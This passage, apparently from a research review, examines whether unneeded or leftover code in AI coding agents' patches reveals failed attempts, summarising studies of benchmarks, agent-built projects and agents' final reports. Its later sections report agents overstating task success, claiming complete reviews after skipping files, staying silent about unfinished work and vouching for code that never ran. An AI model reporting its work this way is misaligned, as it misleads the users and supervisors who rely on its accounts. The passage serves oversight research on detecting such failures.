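A unit that the tests don't need can still affect what the program does. For 3,559 of the unneeded units, a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code, and the researchers ran these scripts with and without the unit. Behaviour changed for 89% of these units. For example, a unit might make the program raise or suppress an exception for an input similar to the one in the bug report. The other 11% made no difference in any script and included duplicate checks. An abandoned function could be in either group, since a script might call it directly.

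The scripts also made it possible to use a stronger oracle, under which a unit counts as needed if the tests require it or if removing it would undo behaviour that the developers' own patch also has. Using this oracle reverses the comparison between agents and developers on SWE-bench Verified.

| What makes a unit needed | Agents' NP for code | Developers' NP for code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
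| A hidden test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| A test fails, or behaviour shared with the developers' patch changes | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| A test fails, or any behaviour changes | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

Agents left slightly less unneeded code than developers when judged by the hidden tests alone, but more when judged by the stronger oracle. Part of this reversal follows from the definition, because any developer code that changes behaviour automatically matches the developers' patch, while an agent's code matches it only if the developers made the same choice. The stronger oracle reclassified 84% of the developers' doubtful units as needed, but only 35% of the agents'.

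Neither result clearly shows a supervisor how much unneeded code is normal. Patch size is no better a guide. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 0.86 times as many counting code alone. Most of the extra edits were tests.

### Unneeded code and success across models

On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between resolve rate and NP for code was −0.59, and it was still −0.52 after Goel and colleagues adjusted for which tasks each model had solved. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68.1% of the tasks with an NP of 0.767, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.6% with an NP of 0.866. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was −0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero.

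A company that chose a model by how tidy its successful patches were could therefore end up with one that fails more often. But this comparison is between models, so GPT-6.1 Sol's failed runs might still contain much more unneeded code than its successful ones. In that case, the unneeded code would help someone who supervises only that model detect failures.

### Finding unneeded code without the hidden tests

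Supervisors can't apply the method in its original form because they don't have the hidden tests. Goel and colleagues tried three substitutes on SWE-bench Verified.

The simplest approach was to stop the agent the first time its own tests all passed. In the 3,031 runs graded this way, where the agent had kept editing after that point, 97.3% of the early patches already passed the hidden tests. But they contained only 2% fewer code units than the final patches, so stopping early would have removed little code.

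Each model, or a closely related model, also audited its patch by trying to justify every change and dropping the ones it couldn't. Under the stronger oracle, 65.7% of the dropped code units were unneeded. But the audit missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches.

The remaining method reverted each unit and kept the reversion if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the units it removed were needed, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. It also worked on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the others had no agent-written test that could run on its own.

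This last method would flag needed code more often than leftover code. Even its correct flags would have been false warnings of failure, because all of these patches had passed the hidden tests.

### What the method cannot trace

The study is strong evidence that successful patches contain little leftover debugging code, but weaker evidence about failed runs, partly because every run it examined succeeded. An agent that runs out of time or gives up may stop mid-repair and leave several attempted fixes in the files.

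A serious attempt at a solution counts as a fix step even if it fails. The 83% of unneeded code that came from fix steps therefore includes both superfluous parts of the final solution and any code left from earlier, abandoned attempts, and the published counts don't separate the two. Tracing each unit to the last step that changed it also hides some experiments. If an agent writes a block while probing and later adjusts one line of it as part of the fix, the whole block counts as coming from a fix step.

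Testing one unit at a time can miss leftover code that other leftover code depends on. Suppose another file in the invoice program still imports `read_date` but never calls it. Removing the function alone would crash the program, so the function would count as needed, even though the function and the import could be deleted together.

The method starts from the final patch, so it can't trace a wrong solution that the agent wrote and then deleted. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to start from the agent's attempts instead.

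### Failed runs that reach the right code

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analysed 16,758 trajectories from three agents and seven models. The models are now old, and the strongest was GPT-5. Their tool, TrajEval, compares what an agent searched, read and edited with the files and functions in the developers' fix. For editing, the main measure is

recall = (functions changed by both the agent and the developers) / (functions changed by the developers).

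The study classifies a failure as an edit-quality problem if the run opened, read and edited at least half of the right code. With two of the three agents, 60% to 69% of the five stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified met this condition. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, the share was 21% to 33% with SWE-agent, because agents more often missed the right files or functions.

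Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 edit-quality failures, all by SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The largest group, 39.7%, showed what they call coherence collapse, where an agent reaches the right code and then overwrites or breaks its own progress. It has two forms:

- In confused thrashing (29.1% of the 914), the agent tries at least three edits on the right file, and none of them survives in the final patch.
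- In near-correct corruption (10.6%), the agent makes an edit that closely resembles the developers' fix, then overwrites or spoils it.

The 29.1% is better evidence of how often agents thrashed than of how often the traces disappeared, because the labels are based on the number of edits and their similarity to the developers' fix, not on what survived. If the labels did match this definition, nearly three in ten of these failures would involve repeated attempts that left nothing in the file where the agent made them, which would be a serious problem for the hypothesis.

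The evidence is firmer for a few cases of corruption. In five runs, the agent at some point wrote exactly the developers' fix. Kim and colleagues resubmitted those five intermediate edits, and all passed the full test suite. Another 25 runs came close to the developers' fix, but most of the 97 cases in this group matched it only partly.

Their three worked examples show how differently a failed run can end.

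| Run | What the agent did | What remained in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, date parsing in Django | Tried four edits on the right file, two of which could not be applied | A change to an unrelated file |
| GPT-5, figure legends in Matplotlib | Made a correct edit, then a second one with a mistake | Both edits |
| Qwen3-32B, a length check in Django | Wrote the correct fix, then destroyed it 14 steps later while attempting the same change again | A script for reproducing the bug |

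Only the last patch contains an obvious leftover script, and its failure is easy to see because the patch includes no fix. Such scripts almost never remained in the successful runs that Goel and colleagues studied, so a leftover script may be a useful warning. The fault in the Matplotlib patch is harder to see because it is one extra attribute in an otherwise ordinary line. In the date-parsing case, a reviewer could notice that the patch has nothing to do with dates, but only by comparing it with the request.

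Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of edit-quality failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter. Nearly all of the increase came from thrashing, while corruption stayed at about 10% to 11%. Thrashing makes a run longer, so it may be partly a cause of the length. Deng and colleagues also found heavy thrashing in the worst runs on SWE-Milestone. Long runs may therefore contain the most failed work, even if little of it reaches the patch.

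The exact percentages depend on the rule's cut-offs. When the researchers moved them slightly, coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56% of the failures. A second researcher labelled 100 runs independently and agreed with the rule on the broad category in 90 of them. In the other ten, that researcher saw a collapse that the rule had missed.

### Failed work in ordinary runs

Shu and colleagues measured failed work in 2,500 successful and unsuccessful runs on SWE-bench Verified. They counted an action as failed work if it failed or if it was a write that the agent later overwrote. The median share of failed work for each combination of agent and model ranged from 7% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4. OpenCode solved about 71% of tasks with either Opus 4.6 or GLM-5, but its median share of failed work was 8% with Opus and 12% with GLM-5.

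One of their warning signs closely resembles within-run churn. An agent reads a file, makes an edit that fails or gets overwritten, reads the file again, and goes through this cycle at least twice. This happened in 8.8% of failed runs and 5.0% of successful ones, but on SWE-bench Pro it was more common in successful runs.

Of these warning signs, only the search loop held up on both benchmarks. In a search loop, an agent searches or reads files at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. On SWE-bench Verified, search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Harder tasks also produced more of them, so part of the difference may reflect difficulty. A maintainability metric can't detect search loops because searching writes no code.

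### Successful runs with a poor process

Failed attempts can also precede a success. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined how agents had reached 1,136 passing patches for 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They merged several successful trajectories for each task into a graph of routes that are known to work, then compared every run with a graph built from other runs. The resulting score goes from 0 to 100:

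score = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × completeness + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage and alignment measure how well the agent's actions match a known route. Coherence is higher when the agent moves steadily from exploring to editing to testing, and lower when it backtracks or retries blindly. Completeness and order compare the stages of work with those in the graph. The outcome score is 100 for any run that passes its tests.

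A passing run that scores below 47 is a "Lucky Pass". Sahoo and colleagues divided the 122 Lucky Passes, 10.7% of the passing runs, into five types.

| Type | Runs | Typical process |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated, poorly organised attempts until one works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that passes because the tests have gaps |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A short run with no testing |
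| Divergent but valid | 15 | An unusual approach that solves the task |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long and unfocused run |

The brute-force runs match the last row of the date-parser table, where an agent abandons an attempt and then actually succeeds, so any code left over from them would be a false alarm. The incomplete implementations are more worrying, because some may be failures that the tests missed. But neither a partial fix nor a short run without testing requires an abandoned attempt.

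The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and was 18.7% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. All the runs used one agent, OpenHands, and ten tasks produced 63.1% of the Lucky Passes, so these rates may not apply to other agents or tasks. The total also depends on the cut-off, and the 15 divergent but valid runs weren't necessarily lucky.

The score describes the trajectory, so it doesn't show whether brute-force runs leave more unneeded code than orderly ones. Researchers could find out by applying Delta Residue Attribution to both groups. This would test the hypothesis better than either study alone, because they would know in advance which runs contained repeated failures.

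A related score, based on the same kind of comparison, would rank a passing run above a failing one about 77% of the time. But it requires several successful runs of the same task to compare against, which a supervisor doesn't have when the task is new.

### What the trajectory adds to a review

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much reviewers lose when they have only the patch and the repository. They gave AI reviewers 339 agent-written solutions to DeepSWE tasks. As a reference, they used 882 comments on problems in the solutions, which a language model had written after comparing them with the benchmark's own solutions.

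Given only the patch, reviewers found an average of 23.0% of these problems. Adding the full trajectory raised the average to 25.9%, but it helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Four more selective ways to present or use the trajectory raised the average by 4.1 to 7.3 percentage points over the patch alone, so even with the best of them, reviewers missed about 70% of the known problems.

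The trajectory can help even when it contains no abandoned code, because it may record a mistaken assumption about the design. In one run, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. Users can register their own conversion functions. Partway through, the agent wrote that it would add a separate conversion path that would still use those functions. A reviewer with access to this message tested the assumption and found that the new path ignored a registered function.

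## Dead code in cleanup tests and agent-built projects

Agents often leave obsolete code in place, whether they or someone else wrote it, so dead code is a weaker sign of a failed attempt. In the date-parser example, `read_date` could just as well be a function that a colleague wrote years ago and the agent replaced correctly on the first try.

### How RepoClean tests cleanup

*RepoClean* tests agents on obsolete code that they did not write. Its 200 tasks come from 34 open-source Python repositories. The researchers made each task in four steps:

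1. They compared a repository's current version with an older one, up to 750 commits back.
2. They picked out code that developers had deleted since then without adding anything in its place.
3. They put this code back into the current version and left everything else as it was.
4. They reran the tests and kept the task only if at least one test file that had passed now failed.

The average task has 257 lines of old code spread over 16 files. The agent gets neither the project's history nor the grading tests. It is told that remnants of an older version are present and asked to remove them without breaking anything the current version needs. It has no feature to write, because the current code already does everything required.

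Because tests can pass with obsolete code still in place, the benchmark measures deletion coverage as well as the resolve rate:

coverage = (lines deleted by both the agent and the reference solution) / (lines deleted by the reference solution)

If the reference solution deletes 200 lines and the agent deletes 150 of them plus 40 others, coverage is 0.75. The 40 extra deletions don't lower coverage, so only the tests can show that an agent deleted too much.

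The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23% of the tasks, with an average coverage of 76.2%. The agent deleted nothing in only 2.1% of the 1,201 unresolved runs across all models, and in 12.4% it deleted at least 90% of the right lines. Agents could therefore recognise much of the obsolete code but seldom removed the right set of lines. Telling them which files to look in helped one of three models a lot. On a subset of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's resolve rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 20% to 17.5%.

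Some of the reinserted code still runs and breaks tests, so it isn't all strictly dead. Those failures give an agent a reason to look for it. Ordinary dead code breaks nothing, so agents may well leave more of it behind than they do here.

### When nobody asks for cleanup

Most requests to a coding agent don't mention cleanup, so three models attempted the 40-task subset again, told only that the repository was not working correctly and that they should fix it. In the table, recovery is the share of failing test files that passed afterwards, or zero if the agent broke any test file that had passed before.

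| Model | Coverage, cleanup requested | Coverage, repair requested | Recovery, cleanup requested | Recovery, repair requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

Coverage fell by 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points, while recovery changed much less. The agents repaired about as much behaviour as before but deleted only about half as much obsolete code. The wording of a request can therefore strongly affect how much obsolete code a patch leaves behind, even when the resulting code works about equally well.

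The leftover code may have done some harm. With it, DeepSeek fully resolved four tasks instead of eight, and Qwen two instead of four, while GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at six. These numbers are too small to tell an effect from chance.

### Deletions that break working code

Cleanup can also cause failures. In 113 of the 200 tasks, at least one test file still passed before the agent started. Agents broke a passing file in 115 runs, about 15% of the runs on those tasks. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also repaired at least one failing file, so a supervisor who saw only the repaired tests would have thought the work was going well. Goel and colleagues saw the same risk when models pruned their own patches.

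In one run, Kimi K3 cleaned up explainshell, a tool that explains shell commands. It deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a passing test to check that the method was gone. A hidden test that had passed before the cleanup then failed because it called the missing method. If Kimi had reported that its own test passed, that would have been true, but the test showed only that the method was gone, not that deleting it was right. The deletion also left no dead code for a metric to detect.

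In all 154 of Astra's unresolved runs, the agent submitted its work as finished while hidden tests still failed. None of the runs ended because time ran out. *RepoClean* doesn't examine the agent's closing messages, so it is unknown how many of them mentioned a remaining problem.

### Deletion within a single file

Part of the difficulty of cleaning up a large repository is finding the obsolete code. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) removes that difficulty with CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks from real commits. The model gets one complete file and a request that requires deleting code in at least three separate places. A program checks that all the required lines are gone and that the rest of the code is intact. Commenting out a line doesn't count as deleting it.

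Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% of tasks correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Newer models have since replaced both. The weakest model got 18.0% correct. In 69.8% of all failures, the model left in some of the code it was required to remove.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then explicitly told five of the models to delete the code and not work around it, which changed their success rates by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Instructions had a large effect in *RepoClean*, but the results don't conflict, because every CanItDelete request already asks for a deletion. Marking the exact lines to delete raised the five models' success rates by 6.5 to 31.5 points. Even with the lines marked, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, now mostly because it deleted too much or added code.

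Agents may leave obsolete code behind partly because they have seen few examples of removing it in training. In a test on just one small model, Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 examples of deletion to the training data, where they made up only 0.7% of the text. The share of CanItDelete tasks on which the model left behind code it should have removed fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who tend to overlook solutions that take something away.

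### Whether retained code goes with failure

The same study compared the developers' fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues with patches from five models, submitted between July and November 2025. Where the developers had removed old logic, the agents often kept it and added a condition or a bypass around it, a pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues call "Guard-and-Go". In one case the developers deleted an obsolete assignment, while the model moved it into an `else` branch. Both versions passed the tests.

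A language model classified 2,358 patches by what happened to the old logic. The table gives each category's share of the passing patches and of the failing patches, calculated from the published totals and pass rates.

| What the agent did with the old logic | Passing patches (1,703) | Failing patches (655) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or replaced most of it | 60% | 27% |
| Kept it and added a way around it | 29% | 29% |
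| Addressed the issue elsewhere | 11% | 44% |

Guard-and-Go, a kind of leftover logic, was equally common in passing and failing patches. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so finding it in a patch doesn't change the probability that the patch failed.

The result depends on which patches the supervisor compares. Guard-and-Go patches failed 28% of the time, versus 15% for patches that removed the old logic, so retention does look like a warning when only those two groups are compared. But patches that addressed the issue elsewhere failed 60% of the time, and including them brings the overall ratio back to 1.

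In the study, failed patches also left far more obsolete code in place. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, agents made on average 65% to 72% of the developers' deletions, depending on the model, compared with only 20% to 30% on the 57 tasks that all five failed. This may be because unsolved tasks are harder, or because an agent that misunderstands a bug never touches the code that needs to go. In neither case is the leftover code a remnant of a failed attempt, so the comparison may support the hypothesis less than it appears to. A supervisor also couldn't calculate the percentage without already having the correct fix.

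The submissions in that comparison are about a year old, but newer models also keep obsolete code. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks where deleting code was a large part of the developers' fix and added a check that the old code was gone. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made 136 attempts. Of the 86 that passed the original tests, 29 still contained the code the developers had removed.

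Much of this code is not dead either. In the most common form of Guard-and-Go, which makes up about 40% of the cases the researchers could classify, the new condition handles only the reported bug and the old logic still runs for every other input, so a tool that looks for unused functions would not flag it.

### What reports on agent-built projects can show

Tests of single tasks can't show how much leftover code a team has to deal with over months. Several companies have described large projects in which agents wrote nearly all the code. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell the agents, and the engineers chose which projects to write about. The accounts don't include counts of failed sessions or wrong closing reports. They can show that a problem occurs and how somebody found it, but not how common it is or whether there was more debt where work had failed.

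*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product with about a million lines of code, all written by Codex over five months. The engineers directing the work, three at first and later seven, used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". This took too much time as output grew, so they wrote down rules, such as using shared packages instead of writing a new helper function each time. Background agents now regularly scan the code for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

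Lopopolo blames the slop on Codex copying patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. If that is right, most of the debt came from work that succeeded. Lopopolo saw the work, but this explanation is a judgement rather than a measurement, and nobody traced the slop back to the runs that produced it.

Continual cleanup also makes code debt harder to use as evidence. If agents remove duplicates every day, they will also remove the ones left by failed attempts. A supervisor at such a company would have to measure each patch before the cleanup agents changed it, or search the repository's history.

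### Duplicates and a missing optimisation in a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so one agent was assigned to merge duplicates. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, which probably contributed to the duplication even when nothing had gone wrong.

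Tests exposed the failures more than duplicate code did. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to block such changes. When stuck on a bug, an agent often kept a running document of the approaches that had failed, which was a more direct record of failed attempts than anything in the code. Such notes could be more useful to a supervisor than any code metric, but they cover only the failures that an agent noticed and wrote down.

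An outside review found one piece of code that did indicate a missing function. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes the source as surprisingly well organised. The source includes code for common subexpression elimination, an optimisation that avoids calculating the same value twice, but the machine code from a few test programs showed that the compiler didn't perform it. Carlini had disclosed that the compiler's output was inefficient, but hadn't mentioned this cause.

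The reviewer found the fault by compiling small programs and reading the output. A search for dead code might have missed it, because a function can run every time and still change nothing. Shape of Code points out that detecting code that does nothing may take more prompting skill than generating it.

### Unfinished features in an application

The clearest link between leftover code and unfinished work comes from Anthropic's account of its agents building complete applications. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a browser-based music-production program. A separate evaluator agent clicked through the program as a user would and compared it with the specification. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

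The evaluator's first report listed several core features that appeared on screen but didn't work. For example, the user could see audio clips on the timeline but couldn't move them. According to its second report, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. A stub like this, a placeholder for a feature that doesn't work yet, is direct evidence of unfinished work, unlike a duplicate or an old function. The coding agent needed at least two rounds of feedback to deal with the gaps. It's unclear from the account whether the agent had disclosed them.

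Using the program was the important step. In an earlier run without an evaluator, a single agent built a game maker in which the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The connection between the characters and the game engine was broken, and nothing visible showed where. Agents were also poor judges of their own work and tended to praise it confidently. Even the separate evaluator found real faults but approved the work anyway until the engineer had rewritten its instructions several times.

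### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents build a web browser in about a week. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system tolerated errors on purpose. When every commit had to be fully correct, one small mistake could stop all the agents, and many would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a final repair pass before any release. A supervisor who measured such a repository partway through would find broken code that the system was going to repair later.

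The agents also left in outside libraries that they had meant to replace with their own versions. These were traces of unfinished work, but Lin attributes them to vague instructions, and a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem. That run also split the program into many separate parts. The repository was badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days.

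In the first attempts, a single agent often stopped and declared success when it was far from finished. Lin's team logged every message, action and command output, so these logs were the obvious place to look for false claims of success, rather than the state of the code.

Outsiders disagreed about the result. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor had published no working commit, build instructions or reproducible demo. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) refers to the blogger Simon Willison's interview with Lin, in which the browser displayed real sites such as GitHub and Wikipedia. Lin told Willison that Cursor had never intended the browser to be usable software.

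Software Improvement Group, which sells a tool for measuring code, gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems it sees. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The score doesn't show whether the browser worked, and settling that dispute required someone to build and run it.

Agents can delete a lot of code when their whole task is to replace it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a three-week project in which agents moved Cursor's own editor from one interface library to another, adding about 266,000 lines and removing about 193,000. The change passed the early checks but still needed careful review, and Lin doesn't say how much of the old code remained.

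### A developer who read every change

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes a much smaller project. He used agents to add support for GitLab, a code-hosting service, to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether automated builds have passed. He first tried Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5, then Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and the second combination needed less rework. He calls the result an anecdote, though he believes much of it is typical.

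The generated code did what he had asked for, but it would have added debt if he hadn't intervened. One agent proposed an unnecessary cache and couldn't explain why. It also wrote complicated logic for an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. In several places it rebuilt web addresses with new code instead of calling the existing functions, and the new code often lacked an option that developers use for testing. He found these problems by reading the code, and he had to argue repeatedly with the agent to get some of them removed.

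One of Doernenburg's examples does show a trace of a detected mistake. Users of CCMenu can connect to a server with or without an access token, but the agent had written functions that always required one. Later code that called these functions without a token failed to compile. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which left the functions as they were and changed the calling code to pass an empty string when there was no token. The program then compiled and worked.

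Every call to these functions would have needed the workaround, while the proper fix was to add one question mark to each function's declaration. Yet the workaround would hardly show up in the usual metrics. Doernenburg noticed it because he knew the program already had a way to represent a missing token.

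## How often agents' reports leave out failures

Leftover code gives a supervisor new information about a failure only if the agent's report omits or misstates that failure. Such reports are common. In a random sample of coding sessions, more than a third of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim. In a test of file reviews, agents left most reviews unfinished, and they did not disclose this in four out of five reports on the unfinished ones.

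### False claims in ordinary coding sessions

Yang and colleagues randomly picked 500 coding sessions from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of logged sessions, and took one report from each where they could. They excluded 32 reports that did not clearly describe work on a task, which left 435. One researcher labelled the claims in each report by comparing them with the preceding conversation and tool calls, and another checked the labels. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and they left claims unresolved when the records were not enough to settle them.

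Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share may be higher, because a report whose doubtful claims all stayed unresolved counts as having no unfaithful claims. The sample covers only developers who agreed to public logging.

The 37.2% is not a rate of unreported failure, because a false claim doesn't always hide a failure. In one session, an agent did create four to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. A report can also match the records and still leave out a failure that the records don't reveal. The swapped days and months in the date-parser example would be such a failure.

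Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied developers' complaints in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for points where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, 22.6% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, the agent said a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed. Because the figure is a share of complaints, it leaves out false reports that developers believed.

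Agents seldom corrected themselves. Only 1,504 episodes, counting all kinds, had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem before the developer objected in 3.0% of those.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per user message fell, but the share of complaints about inaccurate self-reporting rose. Part of that rise may come from a shift towards command-line agents, for which the share was 26.7%, compared with 20.4% for agents in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in both, but chance could explain either rise.

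*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull request descriptions are consistently close in meaning to the changes they describe. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are true, because "Fix date parsing for British suppliers" would closely match a patch to the date parser that still swaps the day and the month. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) looks directly for descriptions that do not match the code, and examines how these mismatches relate to what happens to the pull request.

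### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a different set of cases. They began with 1,221 of the self-reporting problems that Tang and colleagues had labelled, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. The records were good enough to classify 339 claims, some of which belong to more than one category.

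| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69%) | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent wrote "All clean" when the output showed only that a code checker had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
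| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

In 110 of the cases of overstated success, the agent claimed that the work was complete when a required part was missing. One agent had to put a dropdown list on a web page. It changed one form, and the program built without errors. The agent reported that all changes were in place, but two other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes.

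In another 71 cases, the program did not behave as promised under some condition. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin on its own with a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The user tried the plugin right away, and it hung.

Most of these failures would leave nothing unusual in the code for a metric to detect. For example, the changes pushed to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests, and the forgotten text boxes were old code that the agent had never touched.

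In one exception, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the tooltip component and never displayed it. The unused import came from an edit the agent never finished, not from an attempt that failed. A routine check would have flagged it, but unused imports are among the most common smells that Liu and colleagues counted in AI-authored commits, so a supervisor would have to look through many harmless ones to find it.

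These proportions describe errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they probably overstate the share of errors that are easy to see. Dealing with one of these errors took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes.

### Silence about unfinished work

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence, so a study that counts only false statements will miss some failures. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts misleading reports as well as false ones. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's input limit, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped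 its review. Twelve models each attempted every task up to 20 times, for 1,140 runs in total.

The researchers determined from the tool calls what each agent had read. They used a lenient standard, under which a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Agents still left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared the final response and any saved report with the list of unread files, and sorted the unfinished runs into three groups:

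- In 52.8%, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 27.5%, it made no such claim but did not mention the gap.
- In 19.6%, it admitted that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two groups misleading. 80.4% of the unfinished runs had misleading reports, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some models' rates are much higher because silence counts as misleading. Grok 4.6's reports claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 unfinished runs, but in another 54 they didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

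The tasks also contained planted defects, such as a security flaw whose evidence was spread over several files. These defects made it possible to check whether misleading reports were associated with worse reviews.

| What the agent read and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
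| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The main reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects most often, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. Admitting a gap therefore doesn't show that the review was good, but it does warn the user that defects may remain.

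In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents. More runs then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reports on reviews that were still unfinished were misleading, depending on the model.

The benchmark has only five tasks, and its designers made them large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. The 67.9% figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday work. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested. A skipped file leaves no code debt, because an agent that only reviews files changes no code.

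### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

A supervisor can learn something from a report's wording alone. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents create, extend or improve other AI agents from written requirements. The researchers compared 61 final reports from the creation and improvement tasks with the coding agents' trajectories, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received.

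| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

Assuming the reports are independent, a split this clean would occur less than 2% of the time if contradictions had nothing to do with the type of report. With only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradiction among them could still be above 10%. But the result makes sense, because an agent that admits a failure has made fewer claims that could turn out false. Supervisors with little time should check the claims of completion first.

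In four of the nine cases, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, GPT-5.5 reported improving how its program read input and saved files. It had made those changes in its fourth round of work, but the delivered version came from the third, and the relevant file was identical to the one it had started from. A search for leftover code would have found nothing, because the reported work was missing from the delivery. Comparing the report with the patch would have revealed the mismatch.

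Nine is also a low count of failures, since Wang and colleagues did not count a report as contradicted just because the delivered agent later failed hidden cases. Only 3 of the 50 agents created from scratch scored above 50 out of 100 on those cases, but 23 of the reports on this work said it was complete. At least 20 of these 23 reports therefore described an agent that scored 50 or less. Some may have claimed success only on the two examples the coding agent could see, but a customer who read "complete" would still have been badly misled.

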